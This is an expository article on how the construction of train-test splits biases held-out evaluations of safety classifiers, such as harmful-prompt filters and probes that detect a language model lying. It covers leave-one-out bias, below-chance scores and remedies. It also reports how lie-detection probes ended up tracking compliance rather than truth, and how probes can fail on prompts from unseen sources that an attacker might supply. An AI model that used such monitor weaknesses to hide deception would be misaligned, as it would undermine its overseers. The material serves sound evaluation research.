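# How the Construction of Train-Test Splits Biases Held-Out Safety Evaluations

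## What a held-out safety score claims to measure

A held-out score measures how well a predictive system does on cases that played no part in building it. The idea comes from statistics and machine learning, where a model that fits its training data closely may only have memorised it, and only new cases can show whether it has learned anything general. In AI safety, researchers use held-out scores to judge both language models and the detectors that monitor them, such as lie detectors and filters for dangerous requests.

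New test cases are often scarce. One of the deception test sets in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) has 54 examples, two from each of 27 scenarios. Researchers therefore tend to draw training and test cases from the same small collection, so the held-out score depends partly on the split, the rule for dividing that collection.

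### Twenty prompts

Suppose someone has collected 20 chatbot prompts, ten harmful and ten harmless, and wants a classifier that tells them apart. Training on all 20 leaves nothing to test on. The simplest split uses 16 for training and keeps four, two of each label, as the held-out set. Four prompts are too few for a good test, but cross-validation makes it possible to test on all 20. It divides the prompts into five groups of four, called folds, trains a classifier on four of the folds, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until every fold has been used for testing. Each prompt then has a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it.

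Leave-one-out is the extreme case, with 20 folds of one prompt each. Each of the 20 classifiers trains on the other 19 prompts. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) notes that researchers with little data favour this method because it keeps nearly every case available for training.

Accuracy is the share of held-out prompts that get the right label. Most classifiers output a score instead of a label, so accuracy also depends on a threshold above which a prompt is labeled harmful. Suppose the held-out set has two harmful prompts that score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones that score 0.6 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier gets two of the four right, an accuracy of 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, the same classifier has an accuracy of 75%.

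AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case, here a harmful prompt, scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The four prompts form four harmful-harmless pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because ranking is what matters in monitoring, and because no single threshold is comparable across different types of classifier or different test data. However, a deployed filter does need a threshold, which AUROC does not provide.

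AUROC compares pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, so the choice of folds affects which pairs are compared. Five folds, each with two harmful and two harmless prompts, contain only 20 of the 100 possible pairs. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows that scoring only the pairs within each fold adds noise, and that this noise increases with the number of folds. Under leave-one-out, each fold has one prompt and therefore no pairs, so analysts pool the scores from all 20 classifiers and rank them together as if a single classifier had produced them.

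Each of these scores should be compared with its chance level, the score expected from a predictor with no information about the labels. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric imaging, gives the chance level for accuracy on balanced data as 50% with two classes and 20% with five. An uneven mix of labels can change chance accuracy a lot. If 18 of the 20 prompts were harmless, a classifier that answered "harmless" every time would be 90% accurate. Its AUROC would still be 0.5, because every pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt would be a tie.

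Some researchers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. According to *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, the chance level for this metric equals the share of positives, which is 0.5 on balanced data and 0.09 with one positive for every ten negatives. A score of 0.3 is therefore below chance in the first case but more than three times chance in the second.

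### Detectors and trained models

Safety researchers report held-out scores for two different kinds of object. In a detector test, they fit a classifier to part of a finite labelled collection and score it on the rest, much as with the 20 prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with about 105,000 prompts (47% malicious) from 18 datasets. Fomin ran each prompt through a language model and trained a logistic regression on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) at the last token of the user's message. A small classifier of this type is called a probe.

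The same plan applies to lie detectors. In the lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), each case is a transcript (a query and the model's reply), and the label is whether the reply is a lie. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The label therefore depends on a separate measurement of how the model answers when it isn't told to deceive.

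In a trained-model test, developers post-train the language model itself (adjust it after its initial training on general text) and then test it on prompts they kept aside. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples. They varied whether the answers in the safety examples contained a stock apology, an explanation of the danger, or both. They counted how often each model complied with prompts from four separate benchmarks, two of harmful requests and two of similarly worded harmless requests, such as how to blow up a balloon.

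When the training answers contained both parts, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the requests in each harmful benchmark, but with only 39% of the harmless requests in XSTest-Safe. After training on explanations alone, it complied with 71% of those harmless requests, and with 2% and 6% of the requests in the harmful benchmarks.

The split in such a test is a decision about which prompts or benchmarks to keep out of training, not a division of one collection into folds. Outsiders may have trouble telling what was kept out. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify, among other things, which alignment evaluations it had constructed after training. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

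"Refusal" and "honesty" mean different things for a prompt filter and a trained model. For a filter, a refusal test measures the share of harmful prompts it flags, and over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts it flags. For a trained model, the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests it declines. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures over-refusal with 962 safe but sensitive-sounding prompts from one benchmark and 214 from another. A second language model classifies each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count.

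A model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so neither the refusal rate nor the over-refusal rate means much alone. Anthropic reports both for its model Claude Opus 5, with high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The second language model, which acts as judge, adds a source of error that is absent when a filter is tested against fixed labels. Kim and Kim checked their over-refusal judge against human ratings and found good agreement (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

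The gap is wider for honesty. A lie detector does well if it ranks lies above honest replies, no matter how often the language model under study lies. A trained-model test measures how often the model lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) aims to measure this by putting models under pressure to lie and separating lies from mistakes.

### Noise, bias and the wrong question

If the classifier for the 20 prompts turns out to be 85% accurate, or 30%, luck is often the explanation with so few cases. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, trained a classifier to tell patients with depression from healthy people by their brain scans. Its accuracy on a large test set was 61%. They then scored the same classifier on random test sets of different sizes, using a thousand of each size. With 20 people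 in the test set, accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%, and with 100 people, from 51% to 79%.

If a classifier is right with probability *p* on each of *n* independent cases, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 100, that is 4.3 percentage points, so nine in ten results fall within about seven points of the true accuracy. Halving the error takes four times as many cases. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, calls this standard error the best case, and found errors closer to ten points in real brain-imaging data, where cases resemble one another and training adds variation.

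Reshuffling the folds is not a substitute for more cases. O'Connell and Speiser split the variance of a cross-validated score into a part due to which cases the researcher happened to sample and a part due to the random assignment to folds. A hundred reshuffles of the 20 prompts would average out the second part but leave the first unchanged. The spread between folds is also an unreliable guide to the error, because every case is used for both training and testing, so the folds' results are correlated. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) ran a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features. The usual confidence intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but they missed it 31% of the time.

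Bias is an error in the procedure that averaging more results doesn't remove. Austin and colleagues generated features and labels at random, so a fair test would give an average AUROC of 0.5, but logistic regression evaluated with leave-one-out averaged 0.23. Holding out a harmful prompt leaves slightly fewer harmful prompts to train on, so a classifier whose predictions lean towards the training average scores that prompt a little lower. A classifier that outputs only the training average gets the worst possible AUROC.

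Bias can also inflate a score, and people do mistake it for noise. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines* reports that Combrisson and Jerbi saw classifiers reach 70% on small two-class datasets with uninformative labels, and that they blamed the small samples. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* disputes this explanation. In its simulations on pure noise, average scores rose above chance only when the procedure pooled training and test data at some stage, for instance by choosing features on the whole dataset before splitting it. With a clean split, the average stayed at chance whatever the sample size. A single small test can still score above or below chance, as the brain scans showed, but the procedure caused the average excess. Collecting more prompts reduces the noise, but removing the bias requires keeping test data separate at every stage.

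An estimate can also be sound but measure a different quantity from the one its user needs. Someone about to deploy a particular filter wants to know that filter's error rate. Bates and colleagues show that cross-validation is better understood as estimating the average error of all the filters that the same recipe would produce from other datasets of the same size. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, they prove the stronger result that, once the feature values are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. In that setting, the estimate can't be used to tell whether this particular model is better or worse than others produced by the same recipe.

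In safety work, the more serious mismatches concern which cases the score applies to. Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset was held out of training in turn. The 0.996 is a reasonable estimate for new prompts from the same 18 sources, but it has a large upward bias for prompts from a source absent from the probe's training data, which an attacker is likely to supply.

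A benchmark can also measure a different property from the one it claims to, and a better train-test split would not fix that. Ren and colleagues argue that many supposed honesty benchmarks measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are correct. On their own benchmark, larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so a developer who mistook accuracy for honesty would wrongly conclude that honesty had improved.

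### Scores below chance

A predictor with no information about the label scores near chance. One that repeatedly scores far below chance must be sorting cases by something negatively correlated with the label, and it is worth finding out what.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used this deliberately. They gave a language model a sum such as 7 + 6 with an instruction to answer in square brackets, and then supplied either the right answer in round brackets or a wrong answer in square ones. Truth and obedience to the instruction thus pointed in opposite directions. On Llama 3.3 70B, every earlier probe but one had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39. Most of the same probes had looked respectable, at 0.86 to 0.94, at telling the model's normal answers from falsehoods it produced while playing characters such as a flat-earther. The reversal is good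 evidence that they were tracking compliance, which goes along with truth in ordinary training data. Scores near 0.5 would have shown only that the probes failed.

Repetition matters here because a single accuracy of 30% on 20 prompts is weak evidence. Tossing a fair coin for each prompt would give six or fewer right answers about one time in 17. An accuracy of 30% on 200 independent prompts, however, would be almost impossible by luck.

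Reversing the answers of a reliably wrong classifier helps only if the forecaster can decide to do so before seeing the test results. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* raises this objection after finding below-chance accuracy in its own forecasts. Accuracy on the training data was well above chance, so there was no sign beforehand that the forecasts should be reversed, and the paper interprets the below-chance scores as an absence of skill.

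Reversing a probe's direction to suit one test set can lower its score on another. Only one probe did well on the brackets test, and its developers had reversed its direction after looking at empirical results. It scored 0.956 on the brackets, 0.196 on the role-played falsehoods, and 0.000 on a test that set truth against a character's private belief.

A low score also doesn't identify the cause of the inversion. The lie-detection probes were inverted because of what they had learned. The logistic regressions of Austin and colleagues had nothing to learn, and their score fell to 0.23 because of how leave-one-out removes test cases.

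## Choosing how many cases to hold out

Holding out more prompts leaves fewer for training, which weakens the classifier. Cross-validation eventually tests every prompt, whatever the fold size, so the smallest possible folds seem best. Kohavi tested this in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (1995), using more than half a million runs of two learning algorithms. The accuracy estimates were too low with two or five folds, reasonably good with ten, and almost unbiased with 20.

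Leave-one-out takes this trend to its limit. But Kohavi also described a simple predictor for which leave-one-out estimates an accuracy of 0% when the true accuracy is 50%. The cause is arithmetic that applies whenever training and test cases come from the same fixed pool.

### Why the training labels move the wrong way

Give each harmful prompt the label 1 and each harmless prompt the label 0. If a pool has *N* prompts and their mean label is *m*, the labels add up to *N*·*m*. A test fold of *P* prompts with mean label *t* takes *P*·*t* out of that total, so the mean label of the remaining training prompts is

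(*N*·*m* − *P*·*t*) / (*N* − *P*).

Subtracting *m* gives the amount by which the training mean differs from the pool mean:

−*P*·(*t* − *m*) / (*N* − *P*).

The problem comes from the minus sign, which means that if the fold has more than its share of harmful prompts (*t* above *m*), the training set has less than its share, and vice versa. The derivation holds whatever the prompts contain and whichever classifier the researcher uses. Austin and colleagues named this negative correlation distributional bias. Parker, Günter and Bedo had described it earlier under another name in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (2007), and noted that when folds partition a fixed pool, the correlation between training and test proportions is exactly −1.

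Kohavi's majority-vote predictor ignores the text of a prompt and outputs whichever label is more common in the training set. On the collection of ten harmful and ten harmless prompts, it should be right half the time, but under leave-one-out it is always wrong. When the held-out prompt is harmful, the training set has nine harmful prompts and ten harmless ones, so the prediction is "harmless". Holding out a harmless prompt reverses these counts, so the prediction is "harmful".

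Suppose the researcher holds out two random prompts instead. There is a 9 in 19 chance that both have the same label, in which case the other label has the majority among the remaining 18 and both predictions are wrong. Otherwise, the fold has one prompt of each label and the training set is tied at nine each. A coin toss then settles the prediction, which is right for exactly one of the two prompts. The expected accuracy is therefore 10/19 × 1/2, or about 26%. The same calculation for other folds gives these results:

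| Prompts held out at a time | Expected accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|
| One | 0% |
| Two at random | 26% |
| Four at random | 33% |
| Ten at random | 41% |
| One of each label | 50% |
| Two of each label | 50% |

Larger random folds help, but even holding out half the collection leaves the score nine points too low. The spread between folds does not reveal the error, because under leave-one-out every fold has 0% accuracy. Kohavi found a similar error with single train-test splits of a dataset of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. A majority vote should be right a third of the time, but with a random third of the flowers held out, its accuracy averaged 21.68% over 500 splits.

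Leave-one-out distorts accuracy mostly when the pool is balanced. If the 20 prompts were 12 harmful and eight harmless, removing one would never change the majority, and leave-one-out would give the correct 60%. Researchers often balance a small collection to make 50% the chance level, which creates the conditions for this error. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a paper on pitfalls in brain-imaging analysis, warns more generally of unexpected results when an analyst balances a full dataset and then ignores that balance when splitting it.

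AUROC is not protected in this way. In the collection of 12 harmful and eight harmless prompts, the predictor from the previous section that outputs only the training average gives every harmful prompt a score of 11/19 and every harmless one a score of 12/19. Every harmful prompt ranks below every harmless one, so the pooled AUROC is 0.

Austin and colleagues reversed this predictor so that it outputs the negative of the training mean. Under leave-one-out, the reversed predictor gets a perfect AUROC of 1 on any dataset with two classes, without using any features. This proves that leave-one-out leaks the test label into the training set. A classifier whose predictions shifted away from the training mean would get an inflated score for the same reason.

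The dummy also shows how fast the leak shrinks as more cases are held out. Austin and colleagues ran it on simulated pools of 250 to 300 cases with random labels, where a fair AUROC is 0.5. Its average AUROC fell from 1.00 with one case held out at a time to 0.55 with 100. With four cases per fold, it was 0.76 when the labels were balanced and 0.88 when one class made up 10% of the pool. So uneven labels worsen the leak's effect on AUROC, although they protect accuracy from it.

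### Which classifiers lean on the average

Few people would use a majority vote as a detector. The practical question is how much a real classifier resembles one. For an ideal classifier, Parker and colleagues write the log-odds that a case belongs to a class as a sum of two terms. For harmful prompts, these are

log-odds = log(likelihood ratio) + log(harmful share / harmless share).

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the prompt's features are among harmful prompts than among harmless ones. The second term is the starting point before the classifier uses any features, and it comes from the training set. In the balanced collection of 20, the starting point is log(9/10), or −0.105, when the held-out prompt is harmful and +0.105 when it is harmless, so each harmful prompt starts 0.21 lower than each harmless one.

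A handicap of 0.21 has little effect on a strong detector, whose log-odds for harmful and harmless prompts may be several units apart. But when the features contain little or no evidence, the handicap can decide the ranking. A larger pool reduces it to 0.02 with 200 balanced prompts, but even that may still decide the ranking if the classifier gives every prompt nearly the same score.

Regularization, a penalty on large weights that developers use to stop a model from fitting noise, pulls predictions towards the training average. This makes nearly equal scores more likely, which explains the AUROC of 0.23 that Austin and colleagues found for regularized logistic regression on random data. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose predictions are further from the average, both scored 0.48 on the same kind of data. When Austin and colleagues varied the penalty on logistic regression,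 the AUROC was 0.48 at the weakest setting and 0 at all the strong ones.

Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) give a small example of the same pattern in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*. They took 20 cases with one random feature and randomly labelled five as positive. Positives made up 21% of the training set when a positive case was held out and 26% when a negative case was. The leave-one-out AUROC was 0.17 for ordinary logistic regression and 0 for ridge regression, its regularized form.

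Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation is at risk as well as leave-one-out. In simulations using it on random datasets, Parker and colleagues observed pooled AUROCs below 0.3. However, a shift in the label mix doesn't affect some classifiers. For example, one that assigns each case to the class with the nearest average is unaffected because it has no term for how common the classes are.

### The size of the error on real data

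The error is smaller in real datasets, which usually contain some signal. To measure it, Austin and colleagues compared leave-one-out with a rebalanced version that keeps the label mix of the training set constant. They used 49 classification datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, and cut each down to 50 cases. The median AUROC of a regularized logistic regression was 0.74 with leave-one-out and 0.81 with rebalancing.

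The two methods differed mainly on the hard datasets and mostly agreed where the classifier scored close to 1. On several of the hard ones, leave-one-out gave an AUROC of 0, while rebalancing never gave one below 0.4. Austin and colleagues then made the task harder by giving the classifier only a two-number summary of each case's features. The medians were closer, at 0.73 and 0.77, but the lower quartile was 0.06 with leave-one-out and 0.54 with rebalancing.

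They also repeated four published medical analyses, and the corrections were much smaller:

| Prediction task | AUROC, leave-one-out | AUROC, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Preterm birth from vaginal bacteria | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Complications of cancer immunotherapy | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, gradient boosting | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, XGBoost | 0.796 | 0.817 |

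None of these changes would alter anyone's view of whether the predictor works. They are also much smaller than the noise in many small studies. In brain imaging, Varoquaux found ten-point errors that were similar across reasonable ways of splitting the data, and fixing distributional bias does not reduce them.

Some statisticians think the problem is real but modest. In *Recent paper*, a discussion of the work by Austin and colleagues on the forum for the statistical software Stan, one commenter says that the issue has long been known and that the bias is smaller for smooth scores such as the log score, which depends on the probability a model gave to the true label. Two models scored on the same data are likely to have similar biases, which largely cancel when an analyst compares them. The commenter agrees that the bias can be larger for accuracy and AUROC, and that balancing may then be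 worthwhile.

We can't rely on the cancellation with AUROC, because the bias depends heavily on the type of model. Geroldinger and colleagues predicted diabetes from waist-hip ratio and gender in 198 people, 29 of whom had the disease. Leave-one-out gave an AUROC of 0.468 for ridge regression and 0.54 for two other forms of logistic regression. The three models scored about equally under every other resampling method in the study. A researcher who used only leave-one-out might have concluded that ridge regression was worse than guessing.

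In their simulations, which used pools of 50 or 100 cases, they compared each estimate with the AUROC of the same fitted model on 100,000 independent cases. In the worst scenario, the leave-one-out estimate was too low by 0.274 on average for ridge regression, and by about a quarter as much for the other two methods. The resampling methods differed less when effects were stronger, samples were larger and labels were balanced.

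This bias is unlikely to make a good jailbreak filter look ineffective. It is a bigger threat to studies of whether a weak signal exists, such as whether a model's activations contain any sign that it is lying. Probes take thousands of activations as input but may have only a few dozen labelled transcripts to learn from, so they often need strong regularization. Under pooled leave-one-out, a probe that detects a weak but real signal could score at or below chance, and the researcher might drop a promising method.

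### Choosing the wrong amount of regularization

Developers often use cross-validation to choose a model's settings as well as to report its score, so distributional bias can change which model they end up with.

Austin and colleagues tested 13 regularization strengths on the immunotherapy data. Leave-one-out favoured weak regularization, with a best AUROC of 0.817. Rebalanced cross-validation favoured strengths at least 10,000 times greater, with a best AUROC of 0.845. Some strongly regularized models that were among the best under rebalancing had an AUROC of 0 under leave-one-out. Geroldinger and colleagues also found that leave-one-out favoured weak regularization on data with no signal, where the amount of regularization does not affect how well a model separates the classes.

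Nested cross-validation, a standard safeguard, chooses the settings within each training set and keeps the outer test fold for scoring. This prevents the choice of settings from inflating the score, but if the outer folds are single cases, the training mean still moves away from each held-out case. In simulations by Austin and colleagues, nested cross-validation still scored below 0.5 on random data. Rebalancing the outer loop returned scores to chance.

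Pooled leave-one-out puts a heavily regularized probe at a disadvantage when a safety team compares it with a more flexible one. The team may then deploy the flexible probe, which is more likely to have fitted chance patterns in the training data.

### The same shift in the features

Balancing the labels does not balance everything else. Suppose a collection has *n* harmful and *n* harmless prompts, and that each prompt has one numerical feature. Let *d* be the difference between the average feature value of the harmful prompts and that of the harmless ones. A test fold takes *p* prompts of each label, and the difference within the fold is *t*. The difference within the training set is then

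(*n*·*d* − *p*·*t*) / (*n* − *p*),

which is the earlier formula with feature differences in place of label means. If *d* is close to zero, the training difference has the opposite sign to the test difference. A classifier that learns "harmful prompts score higher on this feature" then meets a test fold where they score lower.

*Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) identified this as a cause of accuracies well below chance when samples are small and effects weak. In a blog post on the paper, Etzel (2016) works through an example with 12 cases in each of two classes, drawn from normal distributions with means of 0.1 and −0.1. Three-fold cross-validation holds out four cases from each class, so the labels are balanced throughout. In one fold, the class with the higher distribution mean happens to have the lower average among the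 held-out cases, and the classifier gets only one of the eight right.

Jamalabadi and colleagues point out that the effect doesn't average out across folds. The pool has only one value of *d*, so if that value is close to zero, any fold with a sizeable difference in one direction leaves a training set that leans the other way. Reshuffling the cases into new folds doesn't change *d*.

Unlike the bias in label means, this bias cancels out over many pools when the features are pure noise. Some pools have a *d* near zero and tend to score below chance, while others have a large *d* by accident and tend to score above it. Consistent with this, Austin and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.50 on random data once the labels were exactly balanced. The distribution of scores is still lopsided. Jamalabadi and colleagues found that its most common values lie above chance, with some results far below.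 A researcher with one small dataset can therefore get a misleadingly high or low score, so Jamalabadi and colleagues recommend reporting p-values from randomization tests (permutation tests, covered in a later section) instead of relying on the accuracy itself.

Hidden subgroups can have a similar effect. Parker and colleagues note that a class may contain unlabelled subclasses, which even a stratified split may divide unevenly. If the harmful prompts are a mixture of malware requests and requests for weapons advice, a test fold could contain most of the malware prompts and leave few for training, even if the harmful and harmless totals are balanced.

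Etzel regards below-chance results of this kind as a sign of poor performance and low statistical power, and advises against interpreting them as anti-learning. *The Same Analysis Approach* also treats anti-learning as a separate cause, because it comes from dataset properties that put many classifiers below chance under any validation scheme.

### Three ways to repair the split

The easiest fix is to stratify the split, giving each fold the same mix of labels as the whole pool. The 20 prompts would form five folds, each with two harmful and two harmless prompts. Every classifier would then train on eight of each, and a majority vote would score 50%.

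Stratification only works fully if each fold can match the pool's class proportions exactly. Austin and colleagues held out five cases at a time from random data and stratified as well as they could. When positives made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the pool, an exact match was possible, and the AUROC averaged 0.50. At 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, it was below 0.45. The balanced pool fails because five cases can't be split equally between two classes. Parker and colleagues give the example of 30 cases in ten folds, where the three cases in each fold can't be split equally either. They found that even this small imbalance can cause a substantial bias.

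Exact stratification requires the number of folds to divide the count of each label evenly. A collection of 18 harmless and two harmful prompts allows only two folds, each with one harmful prompt.

Rebalancing works for any fold size. For each held-out case, the researcher removes one random case with the opposite label from the training set. If the held-out prompt is one of the ten harmful ones, the researcher removes a harmless one, which leaves nine of each for training. The AUROC of the negative-mean dummy then falls from 1 to 0.5, and that of logistic regression on random data rises to about 0.5. Parker and colleagues proposed the same procedure for leave-one-out in 2007, 18 years before Austin and colleagues published their work in a journal.

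Rebalancing usually removes little training data. Austin and colleagues show that with 50 cases of each label and five cases per fold, rebalancing after stratifying removes only one more case from each training set, leaving 47 of each label. But with only two harmful prompts in a collection of 20, rebalanced leave-one-out would train every classifier on a single harmful prompt, so it would test a much weaker classifier. Rebalancing is also less exact when the labels are numbers, such as ratings of how harmful a reply is. There may be no case whose removal restores the average, so the procedure reduces the bias without eliminating it.

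The remaining option is to keep the training sets as they are and change the scoring. A shift in the label mix raises or lowers the starting point for every case in a fold by the same amount, so it can't change their order within the fold. Computing a separate AUROC for each fold and averaging them therefore avoids the bias. It also avoids a second problem that Parker and colleagues describe. The classifiers from different folds differ a little by chance, and mixing their scores in one ranking pulls the AUROC towards 0.5.

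This repair helps with ranking but not accuracy, which is the same whether it is averaged over equal-sized folds or pooled. The repair also leaves out most harmful-harmless pairs, which adds the noise that O'Connell and Speiser described.

Leave-pair-out cross-validation solves the missing-pairs problem by holding out every possible pair of one positive and one negative case in turn, training on the rest, and counting how often the positive case scores higher. The 20 prompts would need 100 classifiers, compared with 20 for leave-one-out, and a pool with 50 cases of each label would need 2,500. Training that many is practical for a probe but impractical for a language model that needs fine-tuning each time. Geroldinger and colleagues found that leave-pair-out and five-fold cross-validation repeated 40 times with different folds both gave estimates much closer to the AUROC on independent cases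 than leave-one-out did.

A researcher who wants to keep leave-one-out could also report a score that doesn't depend on ranking, such as the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, and lower is better. In the balanced collection, a predictor that outputs the training mean has a leave-one-out AUROC of 0, while its Brier score is 0.277, compared with 0.25 for a constant prediction of one half. Geroldinger and colleagues found that leave-one-out estimates of the Brier score were close to unbiased.

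Rescaling each classifier's predictions by its average prediction on its own training set is not a safe way to cancel the shift. Austin and colleagues found that this worked for logistic regression but inflated the score of a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only one neighbour. Such a classifier can output only 0 or 1, so many cases are tied. Rescaling breaks the ties by the training average, which under leave-one-out reveals the true label. On random data with very uneven labels, the AUROC rose above 0.8.

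For most small detector tests, a sensible default is to use stratified folds and compute AUROC inside each fold, then repeat with different random folds if there is time. Rebalancing is more useful when the label counts don't divide evenly, or when the researcher needs accuracy or a single ranking of all the cases.

### Test cases from outside the pool

All of these repairs apply to a test set drawn from the same pool as the training set. If the researcher trains on all 20 prompts and then collects new ones separately, the new labels have no effect on the training mean, so the correlation between the two is zero and there is no distributional bias. On new prompts that are half harmful and half harmless, a majority vote would be right half the time. Geroldinger and colleagues used independent cases as their benchmark, and when the features had no effect, the average AUROC on those cases was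 about 0.5.

Setting aside part of an existing collection can still bias measured accuracy, even if the researcher does it only once and never looks at the held-out part. In Kohavi's iris example, each run held out a single third of the data, and the average accuracy was still nearly 12 points too low. AUROC is safer with such a split because a single classifier produces all the scores, so the bias shifts them equally without changing their ranking.

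Many tests of trained models happen to avoid this problem. Kim and Kim used four benchmarks that were separate from their training examples, so the share of harmful requests in the training examples didn't affect the share in the benchmarks, or vice versa. Distributional bias therefore can't account for any of the compliance rates they reported.

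## Datasets on which classifiers do worse than chance on unseen cases

Collecting new test cases removes distributional bias, but on some datasets a classifier still scores below chance on new cases. In a patent application, *Data Mining Unlearnable Data Sets*, Kowalczyk, Smola and colleagues (2008) call a classifier anti-learning if it scores above chance on its training data and below chance on other data. Kowalczyk and Chapelle (2005), in *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron*, argue that this is a property of the dataset and quite different from overfitting. A model that has only memorised noise should do about as well as guessing on new cases, not reliably worse.

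### Exclusive-or

The smallest example is the four cases of exclusive-or, a rule with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output is true when exactly one input is 1. The cases are the corners of a square, with (0,1) and (1,0) true and (0,0) and (1,1) false. Each corner's two nearest neighbours have the opposite label, and the corner with the same label is diagonally across.

Suppose a learner sees every corner except (1,1). The simplest rule that fits the other three is "true if either input is 1", which gives the wrong answer for (1,1). The square is symmetrical, so the same happens whichever corner the researcher holds out. Roadknight, Aickelin and colleagues (2013) say in *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* that any machine learning method shown three of the corners will get the fourth wrong every time.

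Distributional bias alone doesn't explain this error. The three training cases include two true ones and one false one, so a majority vote would also get (1,1) wrong, but balancing the labels doesn't help. If the researcher drops (1,0) from the training set, the remaining cases are (0,0), which is false, and (0,1), which is true. They differ only in the second input, so the learner learns to predict true when that input is 1, and it still gets (1,1) wrong.

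A straight line can't separate the two labels. Kowalczyk and colleagues remove this obstacle in their patent application by adding a third input that is slightly positive for one label and slightly negative for the other. A linear classifier can then fit all four points, but one trained on only some of them still gets the rest wrong, so linear classifiers don't fail here because they are too simple.

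Most learning algorithms assume that similar cases tend to have the same label. Anti-learning can arise when cases with opposite labels resemble each other more than cases with the same label do. Contrast pairs, such as a harmful and a harmless request in nearly the same words, come close to this by design. *Antilearning*, a blog post, suggests that competition can also produce it. For example, if Intel misses its earnings target, its rival AMD may be doing well. One commenter objected that market conditions matter more than competition and that the two companies probably rise and fall together.

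### The win-loss game

Kowalczyk (2007), in *Classification of Anti-learnable Biological and Synthetic Data*, modelled competition as a game that can generate any number of cases. In each round, one player, called the mode, wins or loses a large amount, and the others share the opposite result equally. Some players can only win big, and others can only lose big. The label is +1 if the mode wins and −1 if it loses, and the classifier must predict it from the players' results.

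With two potential winners, two potential losers and a stake of 3, there are four possible rounds:

| Mode | Label | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 wins | +1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 2 wins | +1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 3 loses | −1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Player 4 loses | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The dot product, a common measure of similarity, multiplies two rows' entries for each player and adds the products. The two +1 rounds have a similarity of −3 − 3 + 1 + 1 = −4, and so do the two −1 rounds. Each +1 round has a similarity of 4 with each −1 round. The four rounds are the corners of a square with matching labels diagonally opposite, so this small game is another example of exclusive-or.

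Write *k*(*x*, *x*′) for the similarity of two rounds with labels *y* and *y*′. Kowalczyk's condition is that there is some number *b* such that, for any two rounds with different modes,

*y*·*y*′·*k*(*x*, *x*′) < *y*·*y*′·*b*.

The similarity must be below *b* when the labels match (*y*·*y*′ = 1) and above *b* when they differ (*y*·*y*′ = −1). In the small game, *b* can be 0.

The theorem covers kernel machines, a family that includes support vector machines, perceptrons and the centroid classifier, which picks the label whose average training case is closer. A kernel machine scores a new case by comparing it with each training case:

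*f*(*x*) = Σ *α*ᵢ·*y*ᵢ·*k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*).

The weights *α*ᵢ are never negative, and their total is the same for both labels, so Σ *α*ᵢ·*y*ᵢ = 0. There may also be a constant term, but it has no effect on the ranking. Now take a new case with label *y* whose mode did not occur in training. Multiplying its score by its label and applying the condition to every term gives

*y*·*f*(*x*) = Σ *α*ᵢ·*y*·*y*ᵢ·*k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) < *b*·*y*·Σ *α*ᵢ·*y*ᵢ = 0.

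The score therefore has the wrong sign. A new +1 case resembles every −1 training case more than it resembles any +1 training case, and the two groups have equal weight, so its score is negative. Every +1 case with an unseen mode ranks below every −1 case with an unseen mode.

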